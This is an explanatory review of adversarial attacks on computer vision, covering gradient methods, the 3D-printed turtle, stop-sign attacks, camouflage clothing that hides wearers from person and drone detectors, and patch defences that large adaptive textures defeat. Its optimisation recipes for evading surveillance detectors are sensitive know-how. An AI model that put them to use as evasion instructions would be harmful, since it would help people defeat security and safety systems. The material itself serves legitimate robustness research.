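# Adversarial robustness of vision models to physical and 3D-consistent attacks

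## Background: from altered pixels to altered objects

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the best-known computer vision cases, an attacker shifts the colour values in an image file by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that labelled the original image correctly mislabels the altered one. Other attackers change the object in front of the camera instead. They put a pattern on a sticker, a shirt or the shell of a plastic turtle, so that any camera that photographs it produces a misleading image. This is called a physically realised attack, and it is harder to build because the attacker does not control the photograph.

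NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early instances of such attacks to 1988, in work by Michael Kearns and Ming Li, and to 2004, when researchers showed how to evade spam filters. Work on attacking neural networks grew quickly from 2013, when two groups independently found a general gradient-based method for making adversarial examples. Nearly all later attacks on vision models build on that method.

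### How gradients produce an adversarial example

A classifier takes an image and returns one label, usually with a probability for every possible label. Engineers train it on labelled images. At each step they compute a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label. They then compute the gradient of that loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each of the network's internal weights changed slightly. An attacker runs the same calculation but holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient over the pixels. This gives the direction, up or down, in which to change each colour value in the image to make a wrong answer more likely.

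The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step:

$$X_{adv} = X + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true})\big)$$

Here $X$ is the original image, $J$ is the loss for the true label $y_{true}$, and $\nabla_X J$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so every colour value moves by the same amount $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 8$ on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a red value of 120 becomes 128 or 112, which hardly anyone would notice. But an image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values, and the small changes add up inside the network. Stronger versions repeat the step many times and clip the result so that it stays near the original. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label and lowers the loss for that label instead.

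### Models, attackers and scores

Many of the systems people worry about, such as those in cars and surveillance cameras, use detectors. A detector searches a whole scene, draws a box around each object and gives each box a label and a confidence score. YOLO and Faster R-CNN are two widely used families. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, a survey of more than 150 papers, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) consider detectors harder to attack than classifiers, partly because the attacker has to deal with location as well as label, and partly because a detector can use an object's surroundings.

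Both kinds of model compute many layers of intermediate numbers, called latent features, between the image and the output. Some defences check these features for unusual values.

Attackers differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and read the outputs. Without access to the target's gradients, the attacker can build the pattern on a different model and rely on it to work on the target too, which is called transfer. An adaptive attack also uses knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as one that the attacker constructs after the defender has completely specified the defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020),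 even though the defences' inventors had already attempted adaptive tests.

Two scores recur in this field. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which an attack has its intended effect. Wei and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i$$

where $N$ is the number of objects that the model labels correctly without an attack, and $F_i$ is 1 if the model still labels object $i$ correctly under attack and 0 if it does not. If a detector finds 200 people in ordinary clothes and only 50 of them once they put on printed shirts, the ASR is 75%. Definitions vary, though. In a targeted attack, researchers may count only the cases where the model returns the chosen label, which gives a lower figure for the same object.

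Average precision (AP) measures a detector's accuracy from 0 to 100%, and attacks lower it. It combines precision (the share of the detector's boxes that are right) with recall (the share of real objects it finds) over all confidence thresholds. In the common variant AP50, a box is right if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

### Changing the object instead of the file

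To alter pixels, an attacker must access the image between the camera and the model. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* that this requires hacking into the camera system. An attacker can alter an object without that access, and the object may well be their own coat or car.

A physical attacker has less control over the model's input than a digital one. Wei and colleagues divide a physical attack into four steps: the attacker computes a pattern, the attacker manufactures it, a camera photographs it, and the photograph reaches the model. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and cameras add noise and blur. *AdvScene* (2026) lists viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing artefacts and sensor noise as factors a physical pattern must withstand. These effects can easily mask a shift of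 8 colour levels, so physical patterns are usually strong enough for people to see.

They come in two main forms. An adversarial patch is a bounded printed area, such as a sticker or a board that somebody holds up. An adversarial texture covers most or all of an object's surface. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a T-shirt with one pattern repeated over the whole fabric, so that some of it faces the camera from any direction. A flat patch looks narrower as the camera moves to the side and disappears when the object turns round. *Tex3D* (2026), which attacks models that control robots, reports that a flat patch made the robot fail every task at first, but in only 67.4% of trials once the camera angle changed. According to *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), weaknesses like this one have moved research towards textures on 3D objects.

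### Why the early printed examples failed

In 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues made the first printed adversarial examples. They printed ordinary digital adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and found that a classifier still mislabelled many of them. The set-up made the attack easier because they took the photographs nearly straight on and used software to straighten and crop each one, guided by printed QR codes, before classification.

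In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that movement alone makes adversarial attacks harmless to cars. They took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car. To attack YOLO, they cropped the signs out of the first 100, altered each one with three gradient methods, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They reasoned that, at that print size, these distances correspond to a few metres from a real sign. They then ran YOLO on the new photographs.

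| Printed stop sign | YOLO finds it at 0.5 m | YOLO finds it at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Single gradient step | 57% | 29% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS (a slower optimiser) | 34% | 33% |

Two of the three attacks roughly halved detection from close up, but none made any real difference from 1.5 metres. The unaltered signs also did badly at that distance, which left little room for the attacks to show an effect, but distance could plausibly have weakened the attacks too, because the patterns against YOLO were fine-grained. As the camera moves back, each of its pixels averages over a larger area of the print, and neighbouring changes in opposite directions cancel out. Coarser patterns, which Lu and colleagues had made against a traffic-sign classifier, sometimes worked better from farther away. One type cut detection only to 47% at 0.5 metres but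 to 7% at 1.5 metres. Each pattern therefore seems to have a distance at which it works best.

The group also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running YOLO at two frames a second. In one run, YOLO labelled an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and as a stop sign in the rest. A car that takes a majority vote over recent frames would ignore those errors, and this was the group's main argument for not worrying.

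All three methods optimise the pattern for one fixed image, so their failure from other camera positions is weak evidence about an attacker who plans for movement. Lu and colleagues recognised this and left open whether anyone could construct examples that are adversarial under many or most viewing conditions. If nobody could, they thought, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact.

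### The turtle

An answer came within weeks. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put the movement of the camera inside the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for one pattern that works on average over many random views. With the target label written as $y_{target}$, the objective of Athalye and colleagues is

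$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_{target} \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \epsilon$$

The original surface pattern is $x$ and the altered one is $x'$. Each $t$ turns a surface pattern into a photograph with a particular pose, distance, lighting and amount of noise. The attacker draws these conditions at random from the range $T$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws. $P(y_{target} \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target label for that photograph. The logarithm gives heavy weight to views where the attack fails badly. On the right, $d$ measures how different the object looks with and without the alteration, and the average difference must stay below $\epsilon$. The limit applies to the rendered views because those are what a person would see.

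In practice the team replaced the hard limit with a penalty. They subtracted the visible difference, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that the attacker chooses, from the objective. They measured this difference in a colour space built to match human perception. Because they could not average over infinitely many views, they averaged over a batch of 40 at each step.

The attacker must then convert the gradient over the image's pixels into a gradient over the object's surface pattern. For a fixed pose and lighting, a simple renderer makes each pixel a weighted sum of points in the surface pattern, plus a constant. The image is therefore $Mx + b$, where $x$ is the surface pattern, $M$ records which parts of the pattern land on which pixels, and $b$ is the background. By the chain rule, multiplying the pixel gradient by the transpose of $M$ gives the gradient over the surface pattern. Each pose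 has its own $M$, so the attacker computes this gradient for each pose and averages the results. Averaging favors changes that help the attack from most sides, because the effects of a change that helps in one view and hurts in another largely cancel out.

In simulation, the team tried ten 3D models with 20 random target labels each. Over 100 random poses per object, the classifier returned the target label 83.4% of the time on average, though the rate varied widely between objects. The rate was 96.4% for flat images, which had to withstand only modest rotation, scaling and noise. The objects also needed a visible change about a hundred times larger per pixel than the flat images did. Patterns generally have to be more conspicuous to work under more conditions.

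Then they printed two objects in colour. To allow for errors in manufacture and photography, they added random brightness, camera noise and colour shifts to the range of conditions. The classifier was Inception-v3, a standard network for the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. For the altered turtle the random target was "rifle", and for the altered baseball it was "espresso". The team walked around each object and took 100 photographs:

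- The turtle came out as a rifle in 82% of its photographs, as some other wrong thing in 16% and as a turtle in 2%.
- The baseball came out as an espresso in 59%, as some other wrong thing in 31% and as a baseball in 10%.

When the classifier did not give the attack's target label, it often gave a related one. After "rifle", the most frequent labels for the turtle were "revolver" and "holster". If any wrong label counts as a success, the attack succeeded in 98% of the turtle photographs and 90% of the baseball photographs.

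### What the turtle settled, and what it left open

The turtle disproved the general claim that a change of viewpoint breaks adversarial patterns, but it did not settle the argument about cars. It fooled Inception-v3, which is a classifier rather than a detector, and it filled much of the picture. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) added in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* that the turtle worked from different angles but at a roughly fixed distance. The EOT settings support this point, since the simulated camera could look from any direction but its distance varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. When a car first detects a stop sign at 50 metres and passes it at 5, the distance changes by a factor of ten. The attack was also white-box, and Athalye and colleagues state that EOT guarantees nothing outside the conditions the attacker chose.

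In October 2017 Lu, Sibai and colleagues, still sceptical, reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that stop signs built by other researchers to fool a classifier did not fool standard detectors. By December the same group had partly reversed its position. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs, located the sign's surface in each frame, and searched for one pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's average score for "stop sign" across the training frames.

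This worked well on video but less well on the road, where two of three printed signs had little effect. The third, with a far more extreme pattern, was detected in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for a real stop sign nearby. Lu and colleagues also found that patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed, and that smoothing the image undid attacks on a single picture but did not help against the large printed patterns.

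*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) soon contradicted even the finding about small areas. In its outdoor test, a full poster over a stop sign fooled YOLO in 72.5% of video frames, and stickers did so in 63.5%. The poster also transferred to Faster R-CNN, fooling it in 85.9% of frames in the laboratory and 40.2% outdoors. A majority vote over frames would not help a detector that misses the sign in most of them.

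### Surfaces, renderers and scenes

The turtle's pattern is a flat image that covers a curved shape, usually represented as a mesh of small triangles. A surface map, or UV map, assigns each point on the mesh a position in the image, with coordinates $u$ and $v$. The attacker optimises the image, and the map determines where each colour appears on the object.

Differentiable rendering draws a 3D object while tracking how each surface colour affects the picture, and therefore the model's output. The $Mx + b$ calculation is a simple case. Later systems do the same with more realistic light and shadow. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* describes how researchers used such systems to send a detector's gradients directly to the surface of a 3D mesh, such as a car body.

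Real places don't come with a ready-made mesh, but Gaussian splatting can build a 3D model of them from ordinary photographs. It represents the scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs, each with a position, size, orientation and opacity, and adjusts them until renderings match the photographs. A computer can then render the scene from viewpoints that weren't photographed. The blobs' colours may vary with the viewing direction, which helps reproduce shiny surfaces. Because rendering is differentiable, an attacker can optimise the blobs' colours as well.

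A renderer can also pass gradients to other properties of a scene. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2017) tested whether these properties make good targets by attacking the classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-34 on 233 rendered images of 3D objects. In one condition, the researchers altered pixels freely. In the others, they altered the surface normals (the direction each part of the surface faces), the lighting or the material, separately and then together.

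| What the attacker changes | AlexNet: success | AlexNet: visible change | ResNet-34: success | ResNet-34: visible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 5.7 | 99.6% | 5.1 |
| Surface normals | 89.3% | 10.8 | 88.4% | 9.3 |
| Lighting | 29.6% | 25.8 | 14.2% | 29.3 |
| Material | 18.9% | 25.8 | 3.4% | 55.2 |
| All three scene properties | 94.4% | 18.1 | 94.9% | 16.4 |

Attacks on the scene succeeded less often than attacks on pixels and needed larger visible changes, measured as the average difference in the final image in thousandths of the full colour range. The gap in success rates widened with a more realistic renderer that provided no gradients. Attacks through colour, position, rotation and lighting succeeded on 14 of 102 images for AlexNet and 6 for ResNet-34, while pixel attacks succeeded on 99 and 102 respectively.

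The reason is that changing a property of the scene, such as the position of a lamp, can alter thousands of pixels at once, and the attacker cannot choose them one by one. Changes to surface normals have more local effects, which fits their higher success rate. Painted textures give the attacker similar freedom, with a separate colour for every small piece of surface, and this probably explains much of their success. The low success rates for lighting and material are only limited reassurance, because Zeng and colleagues kept their changes small so that people would not notice them, whereas the turtle's pattern is in plain view.

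### What "3D-consistent" means

Zeng and colleagues also observe that pixel noise in a single rendered image can always be explained as a change in the object's surface colour, with one tiny dab of paint per pixel. A second view of the object can rule that explanation out.

A set of images is 3D-consistent if they could all show the same object with the same surface. In the notation of the turtle attack, this means that a single surface pattern $x$ satisfies $y_i = M_i x + b_i$ for every photograph $y_i$.

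If an attacker adds independent noise to photographs of a white mug taken from the left, the front and the right, the three images will not be 3D-consistent. The noise might, for example, raise the red value of one spot on the mug by 8 in the left photograph and lower it by 8 in the front one. Either photograph alone could show a real mug with a slightly uneven glaze, but no single glaze explains both. The same conflict occurs at thousands of other spots where the views overlap.

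Now suppose the attacker leaves the files alone and paints a green leaf on the mug, between the left side and the front. The front and left photographs show the leaf from different angles, and it looks narrow in both because the mug's surface curves away from the camera. In the right photograph it is out of sight. The three images differ, but a single leaf at a fixed place on the mug accounts for all of them.

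Real photographs never match exactly, because highlights move across the glaze as the camera moves and sensors add noise, so any consistency test needs some tolerance. The test also cannot distinguish a harmless pattern from an adversarial one. Comparing views can expose the adversarial noise in the files, but the leaf passes whether the attacker chose it for decoration or optimised it to make a classifier return "espresso". The printed turtle passes for the same reason.

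## Clothing printed with natural-looking adversarial camouflage

Unlike the rigid turtle, clothing folds and stretches, so a pattern that hides the wearer from a detector has to work as the fabric changes shape. The clothing also attracts less attention if it looks like something people normally wear. AdvCaT, a 2023 method for printing adversarial camouflage on T-shirts and trousers, tries to do both, and researchers still compare newer designs with it.

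### Why cloth is harder than plastic

The turtle attack used one matrix $M$ per pose to map each part of the pattern to its place in the photograph. For a shirt, $M$ also depends on how the wearer stands, how the fabric creases and what the arms cover, all of which 3D software only approximates.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, used no 3D modelling. They addressed what they call the segment-missing problem, in which a camera to one side of a person sees only part of a patch on the chest, and that part may not fool the detector on its own. Tiling the patch across the fabric doesn't solve this. An earlier printed patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision (AP) from 100% to 35.2%, but random crops from a tiled version lowered it only to 82.7%. Their design, AdvTexture, is a repeating pattern optimised through random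 crops, with opposite edges treated as joined. Random crops of it lowered AP to 36.2%.

A tailor sewed the printed polyester into clothes, and three people turned round in them 2 metres from a camera. Averaged over nine confidence thresholds, the attack success rate against YOLOv2 was 89.3% for a dress, 77.1% for a T-shirt and 28.7% for a skirt, compared with 9.2% for randomly coloured cloth. The rate was nearly 100% from the front and back but lower from the side, where less fabric faces the camera. Members of the same team later acknowledged that the pattern was very conspicuous.

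### How AdvCaT draws camouflage

In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) restricted the search to patterns that resemble camouflage. They chose digital camouflage, the blocky kind with a few colours, because it is common on everyday clothes. The optimiser adjusts the settings of a camouflage generator instead of choosing every pixel freely.

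The generator uses a Voronoi diagram, which divides a surface among control points by giving each spot to the nearest one. If every control point has a colour, the result is a patchwork of polygons, and moving a point moves the borders around it. But a pixel at a border switches abruptly from one colour to another, which leaves no useful gradient. AdvCaT therefore gives each pixel $x$ a probability for every colour:

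$$w_i(x) = \sum_{j} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - b_{ij} \rVert}{\alpha}\right), \qquad p_i(x) = \frac{w_i(x)}{\sum_k w_k(x)}$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is the $j$-th control point of colour $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how soft the borders are. Suppose the only colours are green and brown, with one control point each, and a pixel lies 2 units from the green point and 4 from the brown one. The probability that the pixel is green is 88% with $\alpha = 1$ and 98% with $\alpha = 0.5$.

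Mixing the colours in these proportions would give a muddy blend, whereas camouflage needs one definite colour per pixel. The team used a method called Gumbel-softmax to get close to a definite choice while keeping the gradient:

$$c(x) = \sum_i c_i \cdot \operatorname{softmax}_i\left(\frac{g_i + \log p_i(x)}{\tau}\right)$$

The $g_i$ are random numbers drawn from the Gumbel distribution. If the generator always took the colour with the highest score $g_i + \log p_i(x)$, it would pick each colour with probability exactly $p_i(x)$. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and at a low temperature $\tau$ nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring colour. Hu and colleagues trained with $\tau = 0.3$, then took only the highest-scoring colour for the finished pattern.

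They also let the optimiser adjust the random numbers, to a degree set by a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Patterns with a low $\lambda$ looked like typical camouflage but were weak attacks, while those with $\lambda = 1$ were effective but looked odd. The team settled on $\lambda = 0.7$.

### From body model to fabric

The team dressed a 3D model of a person in garments from clothing-design software. Such software represents a shirt as flat pieces, as in a sewing pattern, so the finished surface map can be printed directly onto fabric.

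The left edge of a shirt's front piece meets the back piece on the body, but the two are far apart on the flat layout. Stretching this layout to simulate loose cloth on the model can therefore put sleeve colours on the chest or leave gaps. AdvCaT instead smoothly warps a second layout, which joins the pieces as the seams do, then looks up the matching colours in the original. A separate step bends the 3D body and clothes.

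The program then renders the person under random lighting, pastes the result onto a background photograph and runs the detector. The loss is the "person" confidence of the box that best overlaps the person's true position. Training samples camera angles more often if the detector is still confident at them, which focuses training on the sides of the outfit where the camouflage is weakest.

Designers of printed attacks commonly add two more terms to the loss. The first, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

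$$L_{TV} = \sum_{i,j} \lvert \tau_{i,j} - \tau_{i+1,j} \rvert + \lvert \tau_{i,j} - \tau_{i,j+1} \rvert$$

Here $\tau_{i,j}$ is the colour at row $i$ and column $j$. Large plain areas score low and fine speckle scores high. Speckle is also what a distant camera averages away, so smoothness helps the attack survive as well as the printing. The second term, printability, adds up each pixel's distance to the nearest colour in a set $C$ that the printer can reproduce:

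$$L_{print} = \sum_{i,j} \min_{c \in C} \lvert \tau_{i,j} - c \rvert$$

The loss in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines a smoothness penalty with one that keeps average brightness near the middle of the range and another that prevents the colours from becoming too uniform.

AdvCaT does not need either of the two standard terms. A separate penalty pushes control points of the same colour apart, which prevents tiny polygons. The team also printed 729 colour samples on cloth, photographed them and fitted a formula that predicts how each digital colour will come out, so the simulated clothes have the same colours as the printed ones.

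### Results, and two retests

Three actors turned slowly in a circle 3 metres from the camera, indoors and outdoors, and the team took 192 frames per outfit. Over the full turn, the adversarial clothes had an attack success rate (ASR) of 85.94% against Faster R-CNN, compared with 19.27% for an outfit designed without the simulated deformation and 0% for random camouflage. The ASR stayed above 61.5% at distances under 4 metres. In simulation, the pattern transferred well to Mask R-CNN, a closely related model, with an ASR of 92.22%, but its ASR on YOLOv3 was below 30%.

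Hu and colleagues also showed that such rates can depend heavily on what counts as a detection. In simulation, AdvTexture's ASR against Faster R-CNN was 99.98% when a box had to overlap the true one by half, but 1.44% when an overlap of 1% was enough, because the detector was still drawing boxes on the person that fit badly. AdvCaT's ASR stayed above 95% under both rules.

More recent tests have been less kind to AdvCaT. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, compared it by viewing angle with random camouflage and with their own clothes, which they assemble from 76 small camouflage tiles with matching edges and optimise on a Gaussian-splatting model of a person. These are their success rates in rendered images, with 0° as the front:

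| Clothing | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 24.0% | 14.1% | 49.3% | 29.5% | 37.6% | 48.4% |
| AdvCaT | 49.0% | 19.6% | 77.0% | 37.2% | 44.9% | 66.5% |
| AdvTiles | 98.3% | 97.3% | 96.1% | 95.2% | 99.7% | 98.6% |

The first row shows that the detector often missed people in ordinary camouflage too. At 45°, AdvCaT raised that miss rate by only 5.5 percentage points. AdvCaT's success rate also fluctuated strongly with angle when Wang and colleagues tested printed clothes.

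In a second retest, AdvCaT scored 3.64% against Faster R-CNN, compared with about 99% in the original simulation. The retest used many body poses, which may explain part of the drop. However, both retests come from teams promoting a rival method, and such teams have little reason to make an older method perform as well as it can.

### Diffusion models and high cameras

The 3.64% figure comes from *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which designed clothes to hide people from drones. Their textures come from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in small steps. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) had used such a model for flat patches, on the grounds that a model trained on natural images should keep the patch inconspicuous. VFACamou wraps the texture around a 3D body in varied poses and renders the body from all sides, at four sizes and in lighting estimated from the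 background.

Two further terms in the loss keep the texture close to camouflage. One pulls its colours towards military palettes such as jungle green and desert yellow, and the other keeps local contrast near a target level. In simulation, the ASR was 93.02% against Faster R-CNN and 66.86% against YOLOv8, each with a texture made for that detector. Without training at several sizes, the ASR against Faster R-CNN fell to 58.96%. Yan and colleagues also filmed a person in the printed clothes from a drone and found that the attack still worked as pose, angle and distance changed.

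Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, aimed at surveillance cameras mounted high above the street. They repeat a pattern over the clothes but hide the joins: neighbouring tiles overlap, and the program cuts between them along a line where their colours nearly match and the detector reacts little to changes. Their loss also rewards long runs of missed frames:

$$L_{serial} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t w_t \hat{S}_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

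$\hat{S}_t$ is close to 1 if the detector misses the person in frame $t$ and close to 0 if it finds them. The weight $w_t$ grows with the number of consecutive misses just before that frame, so a detection that ends a long run of misses is penalized more than one that ends a short run.

YOLOv5 missed the wearer in 392 of 525 photographs of the printed clothes (74.7%). It detected a standing person in 8.73% of frames and a walking person in 35.63%. In a simulated test with DeepSort, software that tracks people by linking detections across frames, the longest gap grew from 10 frames to 74, too long for a majority vote over recent frames to fill.

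Huang and colleagues then tried Sparse4D-v3, which locates objects in 3D by combining several cameras with information from earlier frames. This might help it resist a pattern that works only from some angles or for a moment. On a small set of recorded driving scenes, AdvSerial had an ASR of 65.84% and lowered AP from 59.97% to 51.91%. The "ASR" was already 36.01% with no attack, so the clothes added about 30 percentage points.

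The team attributes the result to consistent suppression across views and frames. That explanation is doubtful, because a 2020 T-shirt patch with no such training reached 64.61% in the same test. The result still suggests that extra cameras and memory do not provide protection by themselves. However, the test was digital, and nobody in the recorded scenes wore the clothes.

### Measuring "natural-looking"

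Hu and colleagues measured naturalness by asking 93 people to rate pictures of eight T-shirts from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural). AdvCaT averaged 4.89, significantly higher than the other adversarial patterns, while two shirts with common designs averaged 6.08 and 5.05. This is good evidence that AdvCaT passes for clothing in a picture, but it doesn't show that a person wearing it from head to foot wouldn't attract attention.

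Ratings are also hard to compare between papers. For example, *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) had 40 people rate patches, not garments. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 20 papers that called their attacks natural or stealthy, and found that 11 had run no experiment to support the claim. For the same study, 126 people rated simulated pictures of vehicles from 1 to 5. The most natural of five attacks averaged 2.77, compared with 3.93 for unaltered vehicles. Distance, angle and lighting changed the scores, and sometimes changed which of two attacks scored higher. Ratings based on a single picture per design, as in the T-shirt survey, may therefore be misleading.

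Software could replace the human raters if its scores matched theirs. Li and colleagues tested two common measures of how similar two images look to people. SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the human scores, where 1 would mean the same order. LPIPS, which compares the latent features of a neural network, had a correlation of 0.11. On real photographs, the correlation for SSIM fell to 0.36 and the one for LPIPS changed sign. The researchers suspect that adversarial patterns distort the features LPIPS relies on. Both measures also need a reference image, and a newly designed camouflage shirt has no obvious original. Yan and colleagues used a simpler measure, colour similarity to the surroundings, which rose from 64.22% to 75.32% with their naturalness terms, but a garish pattern could also score well if its colours matched the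 surroundings.

A third approach is to run software that looks for patches. Huang and colleagues used NAPGuard, a detector trained to find natural-looking adversarial patches, on 525 real images per design:

| Design | Images flagged, of 525 |
|---|---|
| T-SEA (patch) | 378 |
| AdvReal (patch) | 352 |
| AdvTexture | 47 |
| NatPatch (generated to look natural) | 5 |
| AdvSerial | 1 |
| TRDPatch (designed to look natural) | 0 |

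AdvSerial's rate of one flag in 525 measures how well it evades NAPGuard, not how natural it looks to people. NAPGuard flagged AdvTexture in only 9% of images, for example, although the raters found it clearly less natural than AdvCaT. NAPGuard also performs much worse outside its training data. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that its AP was 99.46% on the pedestrian photographs it had trained on and between 42.92% and 58.15% on four other collections.

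It is also unclear why AdvSerial gets past NAPGuard. Huang and colleagues attribute this to AdvSerial's smooth joins, which remove the sharp detail that they say NAPGuard looks for. But *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found little difference in sharp detail between natural-looking patches and others, and attributed the failure of defences to the overall statistics of natural-looking patches instead.

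### What a natural look costs

Within a single method, making the clothing look more natural weakens the attack. AdvCaT's $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between appearance and attack strength, and Tex3D, the attack on robots, also has a naturalness setting. Yan and colleagues don't report VFACamou's success rate without its naturalness terms, so how much those terms weaken the attack is unknown.

Comparisons between methods are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues see a trade-off between natural appearance and attack strength in NatPatch, since YOLOv5 still detected a standing person wearing it in 75.42% of frames, against 8.73% for AdvSerial. However, they had optimised AdvSerial for that detector and used existing versions of the rival patches, so some of the gap may come from imperfect transfer. In the AdvCaT team's own simulation, camouflage beat the conspicuous patterns at most overlap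 thresholds. AdvTiles reached 97.5% against YOLOv5 in rendered images, about the same as full-body versions of AdvTexture (96.9%) and AdvReal (97.2%), neither of which has to resemble camouflage. A better search may recover most of the attack strength lost by making the pattern look natural, provided that people accept the tiles as ordinary camouflage. Wang and colleagues report no ratings of whether they do.

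## One outfit tested against nine image and feature defences

A camera operator could add a defence against adversarial clothing to the detector. Researchers have published many such defences since 2018, but designed most for patches that cover a small part of a person. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested nine of these defences on people wearing printed shirts and trousers.

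### How the nine defences work

LGS, IDBD and Jedi mask or damp the busiest areas of an image before it reaches the detector. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) introduced LGS, which measures how sharply the colour changes from each pixel to its neighbours. This is the image gradient, which is different from the gradient of the model's loss. LGS damps areas with steeper image gradients more strongly. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), the reasoning is that patch attacks concentrate fine, high-contrast detail in one part of the image.

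Jedi uses entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are. For a small window that slides across the image, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of pixels in the window that have brightness $k$. A window of clear sky with a single brightness has an entropy of 0, and a window in which 16 brightness levels are equally common has an entropy of 4. Pseudocode in *SpaNN* (2025) sets out the remaining steps. Jedi keeps the parts of the entropy map that exceed a threshold derived from clean images. It passes them through a network that completes the shape of the suspected patch, then paints over that area. IDBD combines entropy with the sum of the pixel gradients in each window.

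All three defences depend on the attack being busier than the rest of the picture. This is true of a speckled patch on a plain shirt, but many attackers smooth their patterns with a total variation penalty, which reduces almost the same differences that LGS measures. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found LGS fairly easy to bypass by adding a smoothness term to the attack's loss. Jedi was harder to bypass because lowering a patch's entropy also weakened the attack.

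SAC and NAPGuard are networks trained to recognise adversarial patches. NAPGuard draws a box around each suspected patch. SAC marks individual pixels, completes the marked area into a likely patch shape and removes it from the image. *Segment and Complete* (2021), which introduced SAC, guarantees that the completion step removes the whole patch if the initial mask differs from the true one by no more than a certain number of pixels, so the guarantee doesn't apply when the network misses the patch.

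FNC and APE work on the detector's latent features. At each location in the image, a network layer produces a list of numbers called a feature vector. FNC's designers observed that these vectors are usually longer (in the geometric sense) where there is an adversarial patch. FNC sets a maximum length and shrinks any vector that exceeds it. With a maximum of 20, for example, it would multiply every number in a vector of length 50 by 0.4. APE uses unusual features from several layers to locate the suspicious region, then clips the first layer's features there.

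The other two defences involve training. Adversarial training (AT) trains the detector on attacked images with correct labels. The version tested here was trained only on digital noise of at most 4 colour levels out of 255, and Zhang and colleagues knew of no adversarial training method designed to protect detectors from physical attacks. UDF adds a protective frame to the image. Its designers trained the frame together with an attacking patch.

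Many of these methods help against patches. In the benchmark from *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, patches that hide people reduced the average precision (AP) for people to 30.74%, averaged over 11 detectors. Jedi raised AP to 58.85%, SAC to 60.88%, LGS to 71.58% and NAPGuard to 75.94%. LGS and NAPGuard also removed a printed patch in real photographs. The benchmark did not cover patterns printed on clothes or cars, which the paper leaves for future work.

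### What happens when the patch grows

Before making any clothes, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of patch size. They chose FNC because its design doesn't depend on patch size. They pasted square patches onto photographs of people and ran Faster R-CNN. The usual patch has sides one fifth as long as the diagonal of the person's bounding box. The team enlarged it in steps up to 1.5 times that width, or 2.25 times the area.

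FNC worked against patches of the usual size. The undefended detector had an AP of 37.30%, while the FNC-defended detector stayed above 53% even against an adaptive patch, one optimised with FNC in place. As the patches grew, the defended detector's AP stayed above 60% against patches optimised on the undefended detector but fell quickly against adaptive ones. Against adaptive patches 1.5 times the usual width, it did about as badly as the undefended detector.

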